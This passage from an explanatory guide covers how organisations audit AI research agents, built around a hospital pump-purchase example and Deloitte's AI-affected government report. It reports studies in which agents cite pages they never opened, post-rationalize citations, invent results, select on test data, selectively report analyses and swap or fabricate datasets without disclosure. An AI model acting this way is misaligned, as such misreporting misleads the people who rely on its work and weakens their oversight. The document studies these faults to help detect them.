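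### What does a retrieval log add?

A retrieval log is the part of the trace that covers searches and fetched pages. A useful log records each search, its results, the pages the agent opened and when, and the passages that went into the model's context (the text it can read at that moment). It should also include a copy of each page as it was that day, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal a later change.

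With such a log, the hospital group could find that the agent never opened A's price page and saw only two lines of it in the search results. Or it could find that the agent opened the page but received only the first half, without the sentence that limits the price to orders above 5,000 pumps.

Agents commonly cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured what share of their cited links research agents had opened during the run. The share varied with the set of questions: 9 to 19% for Luna, 16 to 30% for Sol, at most 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and at most 2.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent may still have found the fact in a search snippet, but someone relying on the citation would want to know that the agent saw only the snippet.

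The count was impossible for Gemini Deep Research because its API returns the finished report and links but not the agent's steps. A deployer of such a product can check whether the cited sources exist and support the claims, but not whether the agent opened them.

Agents' logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but even a full log doesn't record which piece of evidence supports which claim, as *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out. Common formats for provenance data don't record this either. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tried to reconstruct these links afterwards. Every piece of material the agents retrieved had a web address, but only six of the 11,241 units of text in their first drafts contained one. Matching by address or exact wording connected just 7% of the retrieved pieces to a first draft. The paper notes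 that the other 93% may still have had an effect, since an agent may paraphrase a page or use it to decide what to look for next.

### Did the source influence the answer?

Wallat and colleagues separate correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or learned it in training and then searched for a document that matched. The second case is post-rationalization, and it produces the same text as the first.

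Some systems write the answer first and then search separately for supporting documents, so their citations cannot reflect how the answer came about. A model that writes text and citations together may cite the sources it used, but nothing ensures that it does. In an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of such citations were post-rationalized, meaning the model added them to support claims it had not drawn from them.

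Developers train newer agents to search and reward them for correct answers, but this training does not seem to reduce post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained in this way with the models they started from, on four sets of questions each. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the twelfth, the trained agent post-rationalized more, by 3 percentage points. The margins of error were often about 5 points either way, so the study could have missed a small improvement. The training probably did not help much, though, because the reward depends only on the answer and not on whether the cited passage produced it.

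Does this matter, if the citation is correct? For the capital of Germany it doesn't. People also remember a fact first and look up a reference later, and a reader who can check the claim loses nothing. The case is different when the reader can't easily judge the claim, or when the sources disagree. Suppose the agent remembers an old price for A's pumps from its training data, finds an old page that confirms it, and passes over a newer page with a higher price. The citation is correct, but it gives the impression that the agent formed its view by weighing the evidence. (Whether an agent's written reasons reflect its actual reasons is a broader question of the same kind.)

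A log can't settle the matter, since a trace doesn't show what a step relied on, but an experiment can. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for how much a claim depends on a document:

score = probability of the claim with the document − probability of the claim without it

Suppose the hospital group kept everything the agent read and reruns the final writing step 20 times with A's price page and 20 times without it. If "$2.00 million" appears in 19 runs with the page and 2 without, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and the page clearly mattered. If the figure appears in 18 runs without the page instead of 2, the score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

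A low score is ambiguous, however, because the model may have known the price from training, or another retrieved page may have contained the same figure. In the second case, the group would have to remove both pages. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the effect there instead. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does this by altering individual components of the model and observing how its citations change, but a hospital that rents a commercial model cannot. Rerunning is feasible for the two or three claims that decide a purchase, but impractical for every sentence of a long report.

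### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleagues with works they had not written, and he alerted the press.

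In an enquiry of 22 August, included in emails that DEWR later released, a journalist listed two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that were cited on six pages of the report. Crawford confirmed that the books did not exist. An article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but the report gave it a false title and used it to justify principles of software design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Newsday (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

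DEWR had agreed to Deloitte's use of AI to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte had never told it about this use, and asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A corrected version came out on 3 October, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page shows that a further correction replaced it in February 2026.

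Deloitte maintained that the corrections, which removed the false references, did not change its findings. This implies that the findings had never depended on those references.

Nothing in the released documents suggests that an autonomous agent did the work, but an agent could make the same errors, and different records would have helped catch different errors. Looking up each reference in a library catalogue before delivery would have exposed the books and the Adams article, even with no record of how the AI tools had run. A retrieval log would have shown that no one had fetched those works, and if Deloitte had noted which tasks involved AI, the department would have known to check the footnotes first. The Carney error is harder to catch, because the article is real and, even with its title corrected, would not have supported the claim it was cited for. To catch that, Deloitte would have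 needed to record the passage it relied on for each claim, and someone would have had to read it.

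## How are an agent's hidden assumptions found and tested?

A manager could check every source in the pump report and never find the three-year service life. The agent supplied that figure itself, so it has no citation.

Only some of the things an output depends on are worth looking for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), a study of programs written by language models, counts an unstated choice as a hidden assumption only if some alternative would also satisfy the instructions but make the program behave differently. The service life qualifies because five years would fit the hospital group's request just as well. The cost comparison also depends on a year having twelve months, but that is too obvious to need stating.

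### Where assumptions come from

Many assumptions start as gaps in the instruction. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), someone asks for a company's loss carryforward (past losses it can deduct from later taxable income), but the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Models often pick a year and answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts such gaps by whether the goal, constraints, inputs or context is missing. For instance, "List top customers" lacks a rule for what makes a customer "top".

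A model may fill a gap with what it learned in training. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, warn that models may share blind spots from their training data. Such defaults can also be right. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found that one model, Qwen 3 Coder, correctly supplied missing details from its own knowledge, which probably improved its score.

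An agent also makes assumptions when it cleans or models data. Suppose it estimates the yearly maintenance cost of A's pumps from published service contracts. It has to decide whether to include contracts that don't cover batteries, and whether to use the average price or the lowest. Any of these choices could be reasonable, but the report would probably show only the resulting figure.

An agent can also carry a value over from an earlier step and lose track of where it came from. It might convert B's quote from euros to dollars at step 6 and save only the result in its notes. By step 30, nothing in the notes shows that the price depends on an exchange rate. Pu and colleagues warn that silent assumptions can have cascading consequences in long tasks, although they didn't measure this.

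### Do agents ask or guess?

An agent that notices that information is missing could ask for it. To test whether agents ask, researchers remove information from a task and record what happens.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each of 500 real software problems. They gave agents either the complete or the shortened version, with a note that they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened problems and Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked none on 81%, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. When the note instead stressed that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate fell to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder still asked nothing. With the stronger note, Llama 3.1 70B failed to ask on only 6% of the shortened problems, but it also asked questions on 93% of the complete ones, so it was hardly distinguishing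 problems with missing information from those without.

When the researchers required agents to ask questions, and a simulated user answered from the full version of each problem, agents solved up to 74% more problems than when they had to guess. Real users may be less patient than the simulated one.

Newer models vary just as widely in how often they ask for missing details. Pu and colleagues gave five of them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on general tool-use tasks but only 11% on programming tasks. Not asking was sometimes justified, because agents could reliably work out the missing detail in a minority of the tasks.

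The deployer's wording also affects what an agent assumes. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than no mention, because agents often settled on a confident but wrong reading. In sets of 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. A manager who tells an agent not to bother them should therefore expect more assumptions in the result.

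*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks, in 20,160 runs. The agents combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, so a deployer can't predict how often an agent will ask from the model's name alone.

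The most useful result comes from tests in which agents didn't get the missing information. Agents finished 77.0% of tasks with complete instructions but only 13.8% without a stated goal, a drop the user would soon notice. Without the stated constraints they finished 77.5%, but every finished run broke at least one of the constraints that the researchers had removed. This isn't much of a criticism of the agents, since they can hardly obey rules they have never seen, but a deployer may miss the violations because the work gets finished as often as before. If the hospital group forbids the use of prices from an earlier confidential tender and nobody tells the agent, it may use them in a report that looks normal.

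*Ambig-DS* (2026) found similar silent failures in data science. When the objective was ambiguous, agents produced a valid-looking file that did not serve the intended objective, and neither asked about the ambiguity nor mentioned it, in 16% to 62% of runs, depending on the model. The rate was 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19% for GPT-5.4. A wrong guess can do more harm when the agent acts on it while operating a computer system. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents given incomplete instructions for such work sometimes changed the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

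Failing to notice these gaps is only part of the reason agents don't ask about them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answer the same question when it is simply posed. They ask for clarification even less after retrieving text on the subject, which is a problem for research agents because most of their work is retrieving text. A deployer could try adding a separate step before the run in which a model only looks for gaps in the instruction.

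Developers can also train agents to ask when instructions are incomplete. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of incomplete instructions and correctly decided whether to ask or proceed in about 84% of all cases. Low rates of asking elsewhere are therefore not a fixed limit of the technology. But questions at the start can't reveal assumptions the agent will make later, such as an exchange rate it picks at step 6.

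### The same data, different conclusions

Even a precise question leaves room for assumptions, including when human experts answer it. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not account for the differences, according to the study's abstract in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019).

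Bertran and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the football data and two other datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so that disagreements wouldn't come from agents answering different questions. Four models produced 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results.

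The remaining 3,303 still disagreed. One task asked whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents had controlled for different variables, used different kinds of regression, and differed on whether to combine survey years and how to calculate the margin of error. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could have mistaken it for the definitive answer.

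The prompt also influenced the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and told others to search for the strongest possible support. The share of valid analyses that supported the hypothesis was much higher in the second group, and across all runs the gap was between 34 and 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible made a much smaller difference. (Someone who runs many analyses can also report only the favourable ones, which is a problem of excluded options.)

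In a smaller test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. This is a single case, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from choices nobody specified. The hospital group could prevent some of this disagreement by stating the service life in its instructions.

The pattern seems to extend beyond these models and subjects. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed in much the same way as human teams had.

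### Requiring a list of assumptions

The easiest test is to make the agent list its assumptions with every output. Wu's results give some idea of how much such a list would miss. Wu had models look for 676 hidden assumptions in 180 short programs, an average of 3.8 per program. Three open models found between 47% and 75% of them under a lenient rule that gave credit for naming any assumption in the right category. Under a stricter rule, which required the description to match the actual decision, the best combination of open models scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assumptions found with the share of answers that are right.

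Current models would probably do better, as Wu tested older and fairly small ones. But GPT-4o compiled the reference list, so models weren't penalized for missing assumptions that GPT-4o also overlooked. Two developers checked part of the list and agreed that nearly every item was a real assumption, but we can't tell from their check what the list left out.

There are good reasons to expect gaps in any such list. The model that made the choice also writes the list, and if it treated three years as a fact about pumps, it has no reason to include it. If the agent discarded the exchange rate along the way, the rate is no longer there to report. (A listed assumption may also have had no effect on the choice, which is a question about stated reasons in general.)

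A more specific request for assumptions can help. In a preliminary test on 30 programs, a plain request scored 0.41. The score rose to 0.59 when Wu asked the model to go through every decision the instructions did not require and name a realistic alternative to each. Combining two models' lists raised the share of assumptions found from 75% to 82% on the lenient count.

*HiddenLens* (2026), a tool for software requirements, asks for four things: the unclear term, the assumption, the risk if it is wrong, and a question that would settle it. An entry for the pumps might be:

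- **Unclear term:** "total cost"
- **Assumption:** the pumps last three years
- **Risk if wrong:** B may be cheaper
- **Question:** how long does the group normally keep its pumps?

The last line is useful because someone in the engineering department can probably answer it in a minute. A fixed checklist of common assumptions is a reasonable supplement but a poor substitute. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) warns that such lists can miss small decisions that change the conclusion.

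### Repeating the run

A deployer can also run the same task several times and compare the results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers, though its evidence comes from one task on one dataset.

Suppose the hospital group runs its agent 20 times. Fourteen runs assume a service life of three years and recommend A, while six assume five years and recommend B. The manager can learn from this that the service life matters, even if none of the 20 reports discusses it, but only if someone compares the calculations as well as the recommendations. Two runs might also choose A for incompatible reasons, which the recommendations alone would not show.

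The number of runs affects what the group will see. If the agent uses a different service life in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one of n runs reveals this is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance is 65% for 10 runs and 88% for 20. But if the agent uses three years every time, the chance is zero for any number of runs.

Each run has to start without access to earlier runs. Asking an agent the same question several times during one run is a much weaker test, because the answers share a history. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains that if that history is wrong, all the answers will be wrong too.

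Fresh runs of one model have a similar problem because they share its training. If many documents in the training data mention three-year leases for hospital equipment, the agent might assume three years in all 20 runs, and the manager would see unanimous support for A. The 20 runs would show that the result isn't a fluke of one run, but not how long pumps last, because the agent never looked for evidence of that.

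Tests with known answers show that a model often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions many times. Even where more than 80% of its answers agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is uncertain because students supplied the runs and did not record the exact model versions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, on the same set of questions, the same model was confidently wrong for everyone who ran it in 28% of cases. Some of these errors came from a bias towards certain answer positions, and a few of the questions may have had the wrong answer key.

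Running the task on a second provider's model helps reveal hidden assumptions, but its errors may overlap with the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company or are both highly accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence that there is no hidden assumption, though disagreement is good evidence that there is one.

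### Changing the assumption

Sensitivity analysis avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the agent tends to assume. The analyst changes one assumption, holds everything else constant, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

Suppose B's written quote turns out to be $2,600 per pump plus $150 a year for maintenance, instead of the $2,450 and $200 used earlier. B's three-year total is still $3.05 million, so the agent's cost comparison would look exactly the same. With T as the service life in years, the cost per pump is:

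A = 2,000 + 300T

B = 2,600 + 150T

B costs $600 more to buy and saves $150 a year, so the two are equal when:

T = 600 / 150 = 4 years

For 1,000 pumps, the totals are:

| Service life | Supplier A | Supplier B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.90 million | $3.05 million | A, by $0.15 million |
| 4 years | $3.20 million | $3.20 million | Equal |
| 5 years | $3.50 million | $3.35 million | B, by $0.15 million |
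| 8 years | $4.40 million | $3.80 million | B, by $0.60 million |

The break-even point was 4.5 years with the earlier prices and is now 4 years, although the three-year totals are identical. Readers can't calculate the break-even point from a report that gives only those totals.

Some pumps will fail early and others will last a decade, but an estimate of the average service life is enough to compare expected costs because both costs rise linearly with T.

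Changing one assumption at a time can still mislead. A seems comfortably cheaper over three years, but if its maintenance costs $350 a year instead of $300, the break-even point falls to three years and A is no longer cheaper. The formula also treats a dollar spent in five years as equal to a dollar spent today. If the group discounts future costs at 5% a year and pays for maintenance at the end of each year, the break-even point moves to about 4.6 years.

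*When AI Analysts Disagree* proposes a more thorough version, in which agents list every defensible choice in an analysis and run every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five assumptions with three plausible values each already make 243. A spreadsheet formula can handle that many easily, but running the agent again for each one takes far more computation. If A is cheaper in 60% of the combinations, that does not mean it has a 60% chance of being cheaper, because some combinations are far more likely than others.

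Sensitivity analysis can only test assumptions that someone has found. If switching to A's pumps would require the hospital group to retrain 2,000 nurses, and the formula has no term for training, varying T will not reveal that cost.

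## How can an organization learn which options were excluded?

The cost formulas for A and B cover only two of the nine suppliers. Suppose the six that never reached the cost comparison dropped out for three reasons, instead of all failing a screen for published prices. The agent never opened three suppliers' websites. It rejected two suppliers because they could not deliver 1,000 pumps within 60 days. It dropped supplier D because the page with D's safety certificate did not load. The agent then compared the costs of A, B and C, but its report mentions only A and B.

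D charges $2,200 per pump plus $200 a year for maintenance, and C charges $2,900 plus $200. Over T years, the cost per pump is:

A = 2,000 + 300T

B = 2,600 + 150T

C = 2,900 + 200T

D = 2,200 + 200T

For 1,000 pumps, the totals are:

| Service life | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.90 million | $3.05 million | $3.50 million | $2.80 million |
| 5 years | $3.50 million | $3.35 million | $3.90 million | $3.20 million |
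| 8 years | $4.40 million | $3.80 million | $4.50 million | $3.80 million |

D costs at least $100,000 less than either A or B at three years and at five. It is cheaper than A when T is more than 2 and cheaper than B when T is less than 8, so it is the cheapest of the three for any service life between two and eight years. Within that range, a manager who compared only A and B could establish the service life carefully, choose the cheaper of the two, and still overpay.

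If D has no valid certificate, its price is irrelevant. But the agent failed to read a page, so it didn't establish whether D has one. A phone call to D would probably have answered the question.

The agent was right to reject C, which costs more than B to buy and to maintain and is therefore more expensive over any service life. A reader would need C's prices to confirm this, which would take a minute, but the report omits them.

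### Five kinds of exclusion

The suppliers dropped out at different stages of the run, so no single record is sure to show all of them.

| Kind of exclusion | In the pump example | Where it shows | What may still be unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never found | A tenth supplier that nobody named | Nowhere in the agent's records | Whether such a supplier exists |
| Found but not opened | Three suppliers | Retrieval log | Why the agent passed them over |
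| Removed by a rule | Two suppliers with late delivery | Decision record, or the trace if the rule ran as code | Whether the rule was reasonable |
| Ranked lower | C | The calculation or scores, in the trace or decision record | Whether something other than the stated criteria affected the ranking |
| Tried and abandoned | D | Trace: a failed step with no later retry | Whether the option would have qualified |

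A reviewer can find the options that the agent saw but didn't open by listing everything in the search results and removing the pages the agent fetched. This works only if the log includes the results of each search as well as the query. This is easier for the hospital group because its instruction names the nine suppliers, so it can start from that list instead.

When a rule excludes an option, the record needs the rule, the value the agent tested and the source of that value. "Failed delivery requirement" is much less useful than "90 days, from the supplier's website, against a limit of 60". The record should also show who set the limit. The hospital group's instruction didn't mention delivery, so unless the 60-day limit came from the group's standing purchasing policy, the agent set it. In that case, the rule that removed two suppliers would be another hidden assumption.

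D is the easiest to misclassify. If the agent summarises its own run, "the certificate page did not load" can become "no certificate found" and then "not certified", which makes D look like a supplier that failed a rule. Anti-bot defences alone make page-load failures fairly common. Recording each check as passed, failed or not completed would prevent this misclassification. Separately, an agent may invent a reason for a rejection.

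Counting the options also helps. The hospital group named nine suppliers, so the records should account for nine: one recommended, two ranked lower, three not opened, two removed by a rule and one abandoned. A program can check this total on every run. The check doesn't show whether the recorded reasons are true, but it would reveal a supplier that was dropped without a recorded reason.

### Options the agent never found

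An option that the agent never came across won't appear in its log, because the log records only events. The search queries suggest where the agent looked. If every query included the words "home care", for example, a reviewer might guess that the agent had missed manufacturers that sell mainly to hospitals, but couldn't get their names from the queries.

To learn which options the agent excluded, the organization needs a list from another source. The hospital group could compare the agent's candidates with the bidders in its last tender, a regulator's register of approved pumps, or the suppliers that neighbouring hospitals use. Someone should draw up this list without the agent's help, since a second list from the same agent would tend to have the same gaps. An outside list will also have gaps, particularly for new companies, but they are unlikely to be exactly the same.

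Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many options are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches:

estimated total = (found by search 1 × found by search 2) / found by both

If one search finds 12 suppliers, another finds 10, and 8 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two searches found 14 different suppliers between them, so about one is missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every supplier is equally easy to find. Two agents that use the same search engine tend to miss the same obscure companies. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the result is best read as a minimum.

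### A record built around rejected options

An ordinary trace scatters the evidence about rejected options over many steps. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes collecting it in a "decision artifact", a permanent record of how a goal became a plan. The software that writes this record sits between the request and the systems that carry it out. Before anything runs, the software lists the candidates that could meet the goal, removes those that break a rule, ranks the rest and selects one.

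The artifact has seven contents. Chernov built a prototype, which recorded only some of them in full.

| Content | Possible entry for the pumps | Recorded by the prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with its parameters and preferences | Choose among nine suppliers of 1,000 pumps | In part: only an identifier |
| The rules applied, with their versions | Delivery within 60 days, version 2 | In part: only inside the text of a rejection |
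| The context at the time | Budget and access rights on that day | No |
| The candidates, before and after the rules | Nine suppliers, then those that passed | Yes |
| The selected plan | Order from A, with the steps to do so | In part: the choice but not the steps |
| The rejected alternatives, each with its reason | Two suppliers, both too slow | Yes |
| The rationale | A had the lowest total cost | Yes |

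This design has an advantage over a list of rejections that an agent writes itself, because when a rule engine removes a candidate, the recorded reason is the rule that removed it.

Chernov tested the artifact with a public library of rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Ten of the rules each came with one sample that complied and one that didn't, which could serve as two alternatives for one request. Chernov compared the artifact with an admission log, the record kept by a checker that receives one proposal, accepts or rejects it, and notes why.

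Chernov then checked which of six audit questions could be answered from each record alone. The artifact was sufficient for all six, and the log for two. Both records showed whether the system had admitted the request and why it had rejected an alternative. Only the artifact showed which option the system chose, what else it considered, whether a compliant alternative was available, and whether an auditor could re-derive the decision.

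That gap is largely a matter of definition, because the checker receives only one proposal and so its log cannot list alternatives, as Chernov acknowledges. The result shows what a record can contain, which is useful when choosing a format, but it doesn't show that human reviewers catch more errors with that record.

The re-derivation test is also limited, because it checks only that the record is consistent with itself. Chernov used the artifact to find the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the rules, then checked that the system had chosen it. All ten decisions passed this test, but an artifact with wrong prices would pass too.

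The method depends on rules that software can apply. Chernov's first rule format could express only 3 of the library's 49 rules, because most rules apply to every item in a collection (every container in an application, for instance). An extended format could express 28. An early version also got 5 of 42 test cases wrong, all involving exemptions. Similarly, if the group's delivery rule exempts suppliers that lend pumps in the meantime, but whoever encodes the rule omits the exemption, the software could wrongly reject an exempt supplier. The artifact would still record the reason for the rejection clearly and accurately.

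*Brain API* is a single-author preprint, and its test of ten pairs of alternatives is small. A more important limitation for excluded options is that the evaluation did not measure how well the system generates or ranks candidates. The question "Was a compliant alternative available?" covers only those candidates. The artifact would serve the hospital group well for the two suppliers with late delivery, but it would omit a tenth supplier that never became a candidate.

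### Do agents exclude options on their merits?

A missing list of exclusions can do harm because agents may leave out good options. Experiments with shopping agents suggest that factors other than quality, such as an option's position on a page, can affect whether an agent leaves it out.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop called ACES. The shop showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, and the agent chose one to buy. In 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate their effect on the agent's choices from the effect of the products themselves.

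They fitted a standard choice model, in which each position has a weight:

weight = e^(row effect + column effect)

chance of selection = weight of the position / sum of all eight weights

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row had an effect of 1.224 and the second column 0.557, relative to a baseline of zero for the bottom row and the fourth column. The second position in the top row therefore has a weight of e^1.781, or 5.9, and the bottom right corner has a weight of 1. The eight positions' weights add up to 22. If all eight products were identical, the agent would choose the one in the top row's second position about 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner about 4.5% of the time. Without position effects, it would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

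All three models tested favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and an increase of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly.

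In a separate test, one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, but GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much. The position bias also persisted when agents received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page, so it wasn't a result of how they read images. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A deployer that had corrected for the original bias would have been correcting in the wrong direction after the update.

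These are 2025 models choosing toothpaste and staplers with no particular instructions, and an agent that has to minimise the cost of infusion pumps may behave better. Newer evidence suggests that the bias persists but can be small. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option presented in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when other signals were weak. For models whose choices responded to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For two others, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, it was worth more than 80%. If the 3.2% applied to pumps, it would be about $93,000 on a $2.90 million purchase, which is close to D's whole advantage over A at three years.

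*A Cue's Hidden Price* removed this lean from its pooled results by balancing the order of the options, and a deployer can do much the same. The hospital group could run the task nine times, putting a different supplier first each time. If the recommendation changes with the order, the ranking is not a sound basis for rejecting any supplier. This test doesn't require the agent's records, so it also works when the vendor doesn't share them.

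### Longer lists and early offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that making an agent consider more options can make its choices worse. In a simulated market built at Microsoft, customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The customers and businesses were invented, and the market covered Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

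The researchers measured how well each customer did:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100 in a restaurant market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

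Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found, however long the list was, so longer lists mainly added options that the agents found but did not open. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better purchases. Instructing an agent to open all nine suppliers' websites would therefore make the record more complete but might not improve the recommendation.

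The agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain the poor results with long lists, since an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first.

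Position in the search results, by contrast, made little difference to the stronger models, including GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 had strongly favoured the first column in ACES. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so a deployer can't assume that a model free of position bias in one task will be free of it in another.

Lists of rejected options rarely include timing, but they should if the agent asks for quotes. Suppose it asks all nine suppliers for a price, A's automated system replies within a minute, and D's sales office replies the next morning. If the agent has already chosen A by then, D is excluded because it replied too late. To see this, a reviewer needs to know when each quote arrived, when the agent decided, and which requests were still unanswered at that point.

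### Selective reporting by AI research systems

An agent can also leave out whole analyses. It might compare the suppliers' costs over three, five and eight years, then report only the comparison with the clearest winner. Every figure in the report would be correct, but the reader would not know the other two comparisons existed.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Machine-learning researchers set aside part of their data as a test set to estimate how well a finished method will work on new data. If they try five methods on the test set and report the best, the result will usually overstate how well that method works, because some of its lead over the others is luck.

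The researchers picked five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They recorded which candidate each system selected. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the other measures had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept making the same choices.

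Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both selected candidates partly on the results they were supposed to use only as a final check. Across 200 selections in each condition, Agent Laboratory's choice of the original best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82% to 31.5%, and its choice of the original worst candidate rose from 0% to 49%.

The systems also excluded data in questionable ways. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see how well earlier methods had done on them. In 7 of 40 other runs, the systems replaced the dataset they were meant to use with part of it or with one they had made up, and some of the resulting papers did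 not disclose this.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the records help detect such problems. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and had a language model look for it. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time overall, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The experiment did not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

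For selective reporting, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. The model caught 67% of cases instead of 32%, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects, slightly more than before. False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain selective reporting. The model would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about 22% of its 310 warnings would be right.

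The result comes from two research systems and one fairly old checking model, and the researchers had planted some of the other faults by hand. A newer model may well do better, but any checker would need to know about the experiments that the system left out, and the finished paper often doesn't mention them. With the log, a person can follow up each warning by counting how many comparisons the agent ran and how many it reported.

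## Are the reasons an agent states the reasons it acted on?

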